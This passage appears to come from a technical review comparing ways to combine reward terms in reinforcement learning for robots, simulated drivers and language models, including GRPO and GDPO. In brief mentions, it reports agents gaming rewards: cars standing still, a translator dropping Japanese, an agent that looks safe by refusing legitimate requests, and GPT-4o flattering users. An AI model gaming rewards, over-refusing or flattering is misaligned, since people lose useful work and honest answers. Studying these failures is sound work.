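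2. Give the policy those weights along with the state of the body and the movement to copy.
3. Estimate the return on each of the seven terms separately.
4. Combine the estimates using the same weights, and update the policy with a version of PPO.

Training took about five days on one graphics card. A person could then change the weights while the robot was moving and see the result at once. In simulation, with 32,768 episodes per setting, raising the smoothness weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 increased the measured smoothness but made the copying less accurate.

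The method was most useful on the real robot, which shook much more than its simulated version when it danced with equal weights. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking without retraining. For a double pirouette, no fixed set of weights was good enough. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end, to come out of the turn cleanly. Finding this schedule of weights took about a day of experiments, whereas ten attempts with retraining would have taken fifty days.

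Alegre and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on equal weights alone. It learned faster and reached a higher total reward than the more flexible weight-conditioned policy did at those weights. The researchers expect the gap to narrow with longer training.

A single policy can also fail to learn some of the behaviours that separate policies would. Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, with a random target speed as an input. It learned only to walk and trot, and its trot wasted energy at high speeds. They recovered the bounce gait by having a new policy imitate the three separately trained ones early in training. A policy conditioned on reward weights instead of speed could fail in the same way. Sweeping those weights shows how that one network responds, but separately trained agents might switch between behaviours more sharply or find ones it never learned.

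Alegre and colleagues then trained a second policy to choose the weights, adjusting all seven as the simulated character moved. Its reward came from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish simulated movement from the recordings. Compared with equal weights, its weights reduced the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees. The comparison did not include hand-tuned weights.

The second policy put more weight on the lower body and feet when the discriminator evaluated 30 frames of movement at a time, and more on velocity when it evaluated only two. The discriminator's designers had therefore influenced the balance between the seven terms without setting any of the weights.

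### Drivers and cooks with different priorities

Training over many weights can also produce simulated agents that behave differently from one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced Gigaflow in 2025, and *SPACeR* (2025) cites it as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. *TerraZero* (2026) follows Gigaflow's approach. At the start of each episode, it can give every simulated driver its own weights on terms such as reaching the goal, collisions, comfort and staying in lane, and it can switch individual terms off. Each driver observes its own weights, so one network can represent many driving styles, and a user can change a driver's style by changing its weights, without retraining.

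Sisask and colleagues confirmed that this method produced the intended variety of driving in their own system. But the method varies only the reward terms the designers chose, within the ranges they set, and real drivers may differ in other ways. *SPACeR* identifies the gap between self-play driving and human driving as a major obstacle to real-world use, because policies that maximise reward may be unpredictable to the people around them.

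Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, instead trained a separate policy for each character. They needed unfamiliar teammates to test a language-model agent in a cooking game, where two players make and deliver burritos. Each of twelve partners received the team's ordinary reward plus its own bonuses and penalties for particular events:

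| Group | Events with two possible weights | Weights | Fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Plating food, washing plates | −30 or +20 | +20 for delivering |
| Cooking | Chopping, putting rice in the pot | −30 or +20 | +20 for grilling meat |
| Sourcing | Taking mushrooms, taking rice | −15 or +10 | +10 for taking meat |

Each group had two events with two possible weights each, giving four combinations. Every run used the same network design, the same PPO settings and 3 million training steps. Most of the sweeps described above changed the size of a bonus or penalty, but these experiments turned a bonus into a penalty. A partner with a weight of −30 for washing plates has a strong reason to leave the washing to its teammate, though it may still wash one if the delivery that follows is worth more than the penalty.

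The team scores suggest that the weights changed the partners' behaviour. In the most open kitchen, the language-model agent and its partner averaged 1,533 points when the partner came from the logistics group, 1,420 when it came from the sourcing group and 337 when it came from the cooking group. These averages combine the four partners in each group, so they don't show whether a penalty of 30 stopped a partner from washing plates.

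## Experiments that replace fixed penalties with limits, products or strict priorities

If washing a plate carries a fixed penalty of 30, the agent can still wash plates when the gain outweighs the penalty, and training determines how often it does. A designer who wants something to happen rarely, or never, can specify that directly. Limits, products and strict priorities each replace the fixed penalty with another kind of instruction, and researchers have tested all of them against weighted sums.

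### Limits on how often something happens

With a limit, the designer sets how much of something is acceptable, and the training algorithm adjusts a multiplier on the penalty until the agent stays within that limit. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, helped make this a standard way to test agents. It records unsafe events separately from the reward.

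In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) first measured how hard it is to control the behaviour of video-game characters with ordinary penalties. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes of penalty for breaking each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

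| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking, so all seven penalties worked for that requirement alone. But lava often lies in the way, and most pairs of penalties produced agents that either walked through it or did badly at reaching the goal. The grid was coarse, with seven values spread over a hundredfold range and one run for each combination. A finer search might have found penalties that met all three requirements.

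Roy and colleagues then replaced the penalties with limits on frequency. At each step, the program records a 1 if the character is in lava and a 0 if it isn't, so the average is the share of time spent in lava. The designer can set a limit of 1% without knowing the scale of the reward. Some earlier work had needed a trial run without limits to find reasonable values for them.

In the same arena, the character learned to satisfy five limits at once, including new ones on speed and time off the ground, and still reached the goal. To do so, it needed a sixth limit requiring success in 99% of episodes. Each run took 10 million steps, while the 343 agents with penalties had used 3 million each, or more than a billion in total. The method also worked with four limits in a much larger world with buildings and uneven ground, where training took up to 50 million steps.

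Limits can also replace most of the reward for a walking robot. Designers often use more than ten reward terms for these robots, and tuning them can take months. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, kept only three terms, for following the commanded movement, using little torque and acting smoothly. They turned the other requirements into limits in physical units. Some restrict how often something may happen, such as a joint leaving its safe range or the robot's trunk touching the ground. Others restrict an average, such as how fast the feet slide. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet 10 cm can enter that height, and the joint limits can come from the file that describes the robot.

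Such limits carry over to a new robot more easily than weights do, because 10 cm means the same thing on a heavy robot as on a light one. Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. For each new robot, they scaled the weight on torque by the robot's mass and then adjusted only that weight. They judged the resulting controllers to be about as good as the best earlier ones, so the benefit was that they needed less tuning.

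The engineer also decides more in advance. One limit requires the feet to touch the ground at roughly the times the engineer chose, such as those of a trot, whereas the robot that Fu and colleagues trained with an energy penalty found its own gaits.

### Multiplying progress by compliance

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained simulated cars with a product in place of a sum:

R = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

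Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step. Each p is 1 while the car obeys a particular rule and falls towards 0 while the car breaks it. Serious infractions, such as hitting something or running a red light, end the episode. T subtracts one more point for those two infractions and is otherwise zero.

The factor for speeding falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A car doing 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone covers ground 8% faster but keeps only half the reward, so it earns 46% less per second than it would at the limit. With a weighted sum, speeding raises the total reward whenever the extra progress is worth more than the penalty, but the product reduces the value of the extra progress too. The whole route is worth 100 points and each stretch is rewarded only once, so the car can't make up the loss by driving further.

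A violation can still make later progress possible. A car that uses the oncoming lane to pass a parked van earns nothing for that stretch, because the factor there is 0, but it can then earn points for the rest of the route. Jaeger and colleagues want this flexibility for minor rules, which a car may need to break to avoid a crash. For crashes, they end the episode, so the car loses all the remaining points.

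That loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. A car that crashes loses 91 points after 10% of the route but only 6 after 95%. In nuPlan, a simulator that replays real traffic in 15-second scenes, a car that had finished its route had no points left to lose. Cars trained there drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this with a bonus for surviving, which made up 60 of the 100 available points, so the designer still had to choose a weight.

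Their main comparison used CARLA, another driving simulator. The summed reward, taken from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for how closely the car matches the speed, position and heading that a set of hand-written rules would choose. The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs, for two batch sizes (the number of samples used in each update of the network).

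| Batch size | Summed reward | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

The summed reward gives the car more guidance at each step, which helped with small batches. With large batches, the cars stayed still on many routes because a stationary car scores well on position and heading. Some cars trained with smaller batches at first learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed.

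Large batches matter because they let many simulators run at once. With a batch size of 16,384 and 300 million samples, the product reward reached a score of 64, compared with 31 for a similar set-up with 10 million samples. Jaeger and colleagues do not report a run with the summed reward at that scale. Their comparison also changed more than how the reward terms are combined, since Roach's terms depend on a rule-based planner and the product reward does not.

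In nuPlan, a summed reward did better. The simulator's score includes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, obeying the speed limit and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. Jaeger and colleagues trained a car with those terms added in the same ratio and with twice as many samples. Its score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 when other traffic followed a recording and from 90.6 to 93.1 when other traffic reacted to the car. The extra samples may explain part of the gain.

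The same sum worked badly in CARLA, where a car that never moves can earn 11 of the 16 parts of the reward, for comfort, legal speed and distance from danger. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, so training is less likely to produce a car that stands still. Adding the terms therefore worked well when the measure of success was largely a sum with known weights and the car was unlikely to learn to stand still.

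### Giving an order of priority

Under strict priority, the designer only ranks the goals, and no gain on a lower goal can justify a loss on a higher one. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) tests this on a simulated delivery robot. The robot's first priority is to avoid steps higher than about 10 cm, which may stop it, and its second is to keep off lawns, as its owner wants. Jia and How applied this order to an already trained policy that proposes 16 paths at a time, adjusting the paths as the robot drove. Because the order wasn't used in training, the results are only indirect evidence about rewards.

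The method shifts each path to reduce the lawn cost, and puts just enough weight on the step cost to make that cost fall at a set rate. Suppose the set rate is 1 and a path can shift only left or right. Shifting left moves the path off the lawn but raises the step cost at a rate of 2. The table uses invented numbers to compare the method with a fixed weight of 2 on steps.

| Rate at which shifting left reduces the lawn cost | Shift with a fixed weight of 2 | Weight under strict priority | Shift under strict priority |
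|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to the right | 1.75 | 0.5 to the right |
| 30 | 26 to the left | 15.25 | 0.5 to the right |

The fixed weight keeps the robot safe in the first case but leads it towards the step in the second. Under strict priority, the weight increases when the lawn attracts the robot more strongly, so the path moves away from the step in both cases.

The method then chooses among the adjusted paths. It discards those clearly worse than the best on steps, then those clearly worse on lawn, and then those that make less progress.

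Jia and How ran 60 deliveries three times with each method. For the weighted sum, they tried 12 settings on seven of the deliveries and kept the best three.

| Average per 60 deliveries | No adjustment | Weighted sums | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 44.3 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Trips that avoided lawns entirely | 17.3 | 22.3–23.0 | 49.3 |
| Failures at a high step | 12.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
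| Metres on lawn per trip | 9.2 | 6.3–6.8 | 2.6 |
| Metres driven per trip | 27.2 | 27.4–27.7 | 36.9 |

The trips ranged from 9 to 66 metres, and a long route can build up a far larger lawn penalty than a short one. A weight that gives steps priority over lawns on one trip may therefore fail to do so on another.

Fixed weights did much better when the costs stayed on a similar scale. In tasks where a robot arm moved household objects, a tuned weighted sum performed about as well as strict priority. Jia and How then studied how much tuning each method needed, using an arm that had to push a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts as the step size, which controls how strongly each adjustment changes the path, increased.

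| Setting | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 95.6 | 93.3 | 73.3 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 55.6 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 89.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 |
| Strict priority, one setting | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |

Among the fixed weights, 1 did best at the smallest step size but far worse than 0.1 at the largest. The priority method used the same setting throughout, though it too failed in a quarter of its attempts at the largest step size. Jia and How do not claim a significant advantage in average success in this experiment, but they could reliably measure that the method needed less tuning and gave more repeatable results.

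The safe range of weights can be narrow. In one simple two-dimensional task, the path had to avoid walls first, lawns second and extra distance third. Only five of 20 pairs of weights kept the path clear of every wall. With weights of 30 on walls and 3 on lawns, the result was about as good as under strict priority. When the weight on lawns was raised to 10, the path hit a wall in 189 of 200 episodes.

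### Adapting the Tchebycheff formula

A designer can also keep the weights but apply them to each objective's shortfall from its ideal, as Tchebycheff scalarisation does. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* introduces PASTA, a method that uses a smoothed version of this formula. A high smoothing value makes the formula behave much like a weighted sum, while a low one concentrates training on the largest weighted shortfall. PASTA lowers the value as training goes on, but raises it whenever too many objectives pull the network in opposite directions.

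The main test used a wheeled robot that had to find scattered objects, explore the area and limit its exposure, as it might when monitoring wildlife. The researchers trained it with eight sets of weights, five times each, and measured the hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a method's results dominate. PASTA scored 0.291, the weighted sum 0.199 and the ordinary Tchebycheff formula 0.122.

Much of PASTA's lead seems to come from other parts of the method. One removes the conflicting part of two objectives' updates before applying them to the network. Without it, PASTA scored 0.187, slightly below the weighted sum. With the other parts in place, a fixed smoothing value that behaves almost like a weighted sum scored 0.262, and the best fixed value scored 0.290. Adjusting the smoothing automatically therefore mainly saves the work of finding a good fixed value.

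### What the alternatives cost

A limit is easier to state than a weight, but it doesn't show what must be given up to meet it. For example, tightening the delivery robot's limit from one close pass per trip to none would replace its Even policy with Careful and add four minutes to each trip. A limit also gives the robot no incentive to make fewer close passes once it complies, even if doing so would add almost no time.

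A limit that the agent can't meet may ruin training. Roy and colleagues showed this with a character that was required, for the first 7.5 million steps, never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing, the updates grew with it, and performance collapsed. They prevented the collapse by making the multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1.

This repair leaves almost no weight for the task while several limits remain unmet, because their multipliers take up nearly all of the total. With five limits, the character learned to obey them all but never reached the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore added the sixth limit, on success itself, and used its multiplier as the weight on the main reward whenever that weight would otherwise be smaller. The designer then also has to choose an acceptable success rate, and a poor choice can conflict with the other limits.

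Kim and colleagues used a barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the robot approaches a limit. They avoided multipliers, which they describe as sensitive to their settings and often unstable. A barrier works only if the robot starts within its limits, which an untrained robot rarely does, so their method temporarily loosens any limit that the robot breaks. If the limit is 1 jolt per trip and the robot averages 6, the temporary limit might be 6.1, and it tightens as the robot improves.

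Strict priority has its own drawback, because it ignores how much the lower goals lose. Taken literally, a rule that puts staying off lawns ahead of making progress would send a delivery robot on a kilometre-long detour to avoid a metre of grass. Jia and How's robot drove about 9 metres further per trip under strict priority than with the weighted sums, although some of that distance may come from completing more deliveries. In three of its 180 trips, it followed low-penalty ground into a dead end that it could not climb out of.

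Their method relaxes the rule with tolerances. When it chooses among the 16 paths, it treats step costs within 0.1 of the best as equal, and does the same for lawn costs within 0.05. A wider tolerance on step costs would let the robot accept more risk on the steps to stay off the grass, so the designer still has to decide how large a loss on the higher-priority goal is too small to matter.

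## Experiments on combining rewards in language-model training

A language model's answer may have to be correct, in the right format, short and safe. Most projects score these qualities separately and combine the scores in a weighted sum, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Many of the terms are yes-or-no checks, worth 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Some terms support each other. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven terms to train models to write code, and a program has to compile before it can pass any tests. Terms can also conflict, as when the same group trains agents to finish tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in what they read. An agent can look safe by refusing legitimate requests as well as malicious ones.

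### What GRPO does to the weights

Projects then usually train on the total with GRPO:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. Calculate each answer's total reward R.
3. Subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

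Within one group, the division leaves the balance between the terms alone, because it divides every answer's score by the same number. But it changes how much each prompt counts, and this can cancel a weight completely. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.1, and the model writes four answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Totals | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct, two in the right format | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |
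| All four in the right format, two correct | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87 |

The designer gave format a tenth of the weight of correctness, but the two questions have equally strong effects on the model's training. Any positive weight on format would give the same advantages for the first question.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the general result that GRPO's expected update usually differs from the gradient of the original objective. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards can also magnify noise. If a scoring model gives four equally good answers slightly different scores, GRPO rescales those differences to the same spread as large differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, and made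 little difference on mathematics with reliable yes-or-no rewards.

Removing it does not solve the older problem of units. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage is almost entirely about the second reward. (Adding a reward also dilutes those already there, which OpenAI named as a factor when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025.)

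Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained model to the original only 36% of the time. This rose to 43% without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the combined rewards, and to 69% when each reward was normalised separately.

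### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which researchers at NVIDIA published in January 2026, also normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, because some runs failed to converge without this step.

The paper's main example has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double and the advantages are the same. With GDPO, a reward on which the answers tie contributes nothing, and a reward on which they differ contributes −0.71 and 0.71:

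| Totals | GRPO | GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |

An answer that beats its rival on both rewards therefore gets a stronger push than one that beats it on a single reward.

Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in a second example in the paper, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. GDPO gives none either, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero for each answer.

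Separate normalisation can break ties in other cases by changing how much one reward counts relative to the other. Suppose four answers score (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first reward and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the second. The first three answers have the same total, but GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because only one answer earned the first reward while two earned the second. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, makes the general point that answers with equal weighted totals can get different advantages when each reward is normalised separately.

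The effect can be large. In a group of 16 answers, a check that 15 of them pass has about half the standard deviation of a check that eight pass. Failing the first check therefore lowers an answer's score about twice as much as failing the second, even if the designer gave both checks the same weight.

### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models five times with each method on tool calling, in which a model chooses software functions and fills in their inputs. GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% on the smaller model and from 39.2% to 40.9% on the larger, and both models followed the required format more often. On the smaller model, GRPO without the division was slightly less accurate than GRPO, and the model never learned the format.

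For mathematics, they trained three models with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard school competition, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
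| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though every trained model was less accurate on AIME than before training. On four easier tests the gaps were smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. On programming with three rewards, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers went over the limit less often.

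Other groups have had mixed results. Wenbin Hu and colleagues compared the methods on four programming tests. Average scores were within 0.2 points of each other on three small models, but GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to combine a score for matching the prompt with a score for human preference. Both scores rose, whereas training on either one alone lowered the other.

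### When the easier reward wins

In the mathematics experiment, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues asked whether a lower weight on length would make the 7B model put correctness first. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then repeated the experiment with a conditioned reward, which pays for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. These are the AIME results, again as accuracy and share over the limit:

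| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the length weight to a quarter still left more than 95% of answers within the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises a much easier objective regardless of the weights, and that only a very large difference in weights can compensate.

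A simpler explanation is probably that all four weights were still high enough to make short answers the better choice. Under the plain reward with a length weight of 0.25, the plain GRPO model in the bottom row scores 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.951 = 0.77. The conditioned GRPO model in that row is more accurate but scores only 0.568 + 0.25 × 0.488 = 0.69. It would score higher only if the length weight were below about 0.08, or about 0.10 on the average of all five tests. Nobody tried a weight that low, so the experiment doesn't show that an easy objective wins at every weight. The result looks more like one of the plateaus that the geometry of the Pareto front produces.

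GRPO's division probably made the plateau wider. If the model gets a question wrong in all 16 answers, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels the length weight, as it cancelled the format weight earlier. On the hardest questions, training therefore favours short answers equally strongly whatever weight the designer chose.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers removes the incentive to write short wrong ones, because they receive no reward. It also makes the weight easy to interpret. With a length weight of w, a short correct answer receives 1 + w and a long correct answer receives 1. A short answer therefore has at least as high an expected reward as a long one if its chance of being correct is at least 1/(1 + w) times the long answer's. That threshold is 50% of the long answer's chance at a weight of 1, and 80% at a weight of 0.25.

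The conditioned models responded to the weight. As it fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of answers over the limit, averaged over all five tests, rose from 10.7% to 20.2% with GRPO and from 4.9% to 13.8% with GDPO. But the effect was uneven. With GDPO on AIME, nearly all of the change came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

The drawback of conditioning is that the reward no longer favours brevity in wrong answers. A developer who pays for every token may want those answers to be short too, in which case the plain reward is closer to the developer's goal.

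### Better training or a different balance

A new method can beat a weighted sum by training the model better for the balance the designer chose, or by training it for a different balance. Papers on combining rewards often treat these as one improvement, but the results can help separate them. If one model Pareto-dominates another, it has a higher total under any positive weights, so the method that produced it has improved the training. If some objectives improve and others get worse, the method may only have shifted the balance, and a fixed sum with different weights might have produced the same model.

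By this test, GDPO trained the models in the AIME table better than GRPO, since it improved both accuracy and length. The conditioned reward mostly shifted the balance towards longer, more accurate answers. *CorrGRPO* is meant only to improve training. It keeps GRPO's weighted total but changes the divisor from the total's standard deviation to one based on the correlations between the rewards, so the relative weights within each group stay as the designer set them. Its average programming scores were 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO's.

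In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods, one for each aim. They mainly trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings of these rewards: accuracy-focused (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), balanced (a third each) and efficiency-focused (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

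The first method keeps the designer's weights. After each training step, the program measures the model on a validation set and checks whether the model extends the Pareto front of those seen so far. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by a number between 0.5 and 2, which increases with the front's growth. The table shows accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the models on each front. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

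| Weights | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, guided | RLOO, fixed | RLOO, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 | 0.827, 677, 0.965 | 0.829, 813, 0.940 |
| Balanced | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.825, 683, 0.955 | 0.820, 720, 0.940 | 0.823, 639, 0.955 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.840, 731, 0.967 | 0.830, 565, 0.967 | 0.843, 700, 0.980 |

The guided method did better on all three measures in two of these six comparisons. With a third algorithm, REINFORCE, it did so in two of the three settings.

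The GRPO columns are puzzling because multiplying every reward by the same number should have no effect. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the result should be ordinary GRPO with fixed weights. If the experiments used that division, the differences between the first two columns are probably due to chance, and differences of similar size in the RLOO columns may be too.

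The second method starts with equal weights and changes them during training. At each step it calculates a separate gradient for each objective. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed setting on accuracy (0.836). Its answers were also shorter (650 tokens instead of 831 or more) and clearer (0.980 instead of 0.960 or less). The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The sizes and directions of the gradients produced this balance without anyone choosing it.

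The models trained with different fixed weights performed almost the same. The efficiency-focused GRPO models were slightly more accurate than the accuracy-focused ones. Other training settings had a larger effect than the weights. When Yining Lu and colleagues retrained the fixed-weight models for comparison with the second method, they used a different learning-rate schedule and put almost no limit on the size of updates, and the average length of the GRPO models' answers rose from 650–701 tokens to 831–861.

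### Whether fixed weights provably fail

Yining Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights by claiming that fixed weights "provably fail" to capture Pareto fronts with dents. This is correct, but a language model's front need not have any dents. The model picks each token at random from a finite vocabulary, and its answers have a maximum length, so if it could learn any policy, the polytope theorem would rule out dents.

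They correctly argue that a network's results depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, but the theorem concerns the set of achievable results, regardless of how the parameters produce them.

A real network can't represent every policy, which could bring the dents back, as in the narrow networks described earlier. Training also stops long before it reaches the best policy. Changing the weights during training might produce a better model by the time it stops, even if fixed weights would eventually have produced one just as good.

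Yining Lu and colleagues report models that beat the fixed-weight ones on every objective. The fixed weights already ranked such models higher, but training had failed to find them. The reported results therefore point to unfinished training rather than concave regions in the Pareto front.

### Weights that follow unfinished learning

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observe that models master some rewards sooner than others. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format reward was still improving. Once nearly all answers score the same on a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GDPO magnifies them by normalising each reward separately.

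SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) across the current batch. When Yuchen He and colleagues added SAW to GRPO and to GDPO, overall accuracy in tool calling rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. They repeated each evaluation four times, but this does not measure variation between training runs. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO on the larger of their two models.

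They also tested the gradient-based method from Yining Lu's group. It helped in three of the four tool-calling comparisons, but each step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while SAW added less than 3%. The original experiments had found that gradient-based weighting reached its best models in about 12% fewer steps with GRPO, which would not make up for steps that slow. (Yining Lu's group saved time by calculating gradients only for the network's middle layers.)

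SAW keeps the designer's priority weights separate from its own, then multiplies the two. The model learns from the product, so the designer's priorities alone no longer determine the trade-off between rewards. For a yes-or-no reward that a share p of answers earn, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 if half the answers pass and about 0.1 if 99% pass. SAW would therefore give a safety check that fails once in a hundred answers about a tenth of the weight it gives a check that half the answers fail. That makes sense if the remaining failures are noise, but it could be dangerous if each one does serious harm. The experiments used only two rewards at a time, and none of the rewards concerned safety.

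*APEX* (2026) uses changing weights in image generation, with four rewards: legible text, human preference, lack of distortion and beauty. It normalises each reward separately, combines them and normalises the result. A reward gets more weight if its gradient is large, if it conflicts little with the others and if its score is far from an estimated maximum.

| Model | Text accuracy | Preference | Image quality | Beauty |
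|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

*APEX* reports 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights. Hypervolume here is the product of a model's four improvements over the original, so it favours even progress. The table shows that APEX scored lower than fixed weights on text accuracy but higher on the other three measures. A user who mainly wants readable posters might prefer the model with fixed weights.

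Each result comes from a single training run. The main experiments also omit a comparison with equal fixed weights under APEX's normalisation, so they can't show how much of the gain came from changing the weights and how much from putting the rewards on a common scale.

### Choosing the balance after training

Two methods from 2023 avoid training with one fixed balance between rewards. Safe RLHF separated people's judgements of helpfulness from their judgements of harmlessness and adjusted the balance between the two during training. Rewarded soups leaves the choice of balance until after training. Ramé and colleagues trained separate models on different rewards and then averaged the models' parameters. By changing the proportions in the average, they could move along a Pareto front without training again.

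Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, extend this idea to programs that are correct but slow. Their reward has no weights to set. A program earns 1 if it passes every test with an input shorter than a chosen limit, and 0 otherwise. The higher the limit, the more efficient a program must be to pass. They trained models from the same starting point with limits from 100 to a million, and with no limit, then evaluated every model on the full set of tests.

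All the models solved about the same share of hard problems. Models trained on loose tests more often ran out of time or memory, while those trained on strict tests more often gave wrong answers. Some of the slow programs also contained hidden bugs, but the pattern remained when Zheng and colleagues reclassified them.

They then combined the parameters θ of a loosely tested model A and a strictly tested model B:

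θ = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

Values of α between 0 and 1 gave the same trade-off as training a separate model for each limit, and values outside that range extended it. From −0.5 to 1.5, the models solved nearly the same share of problems but failed in different ways. At α = 2, the model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on problems that both solved. At more extreme values, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing an answer.

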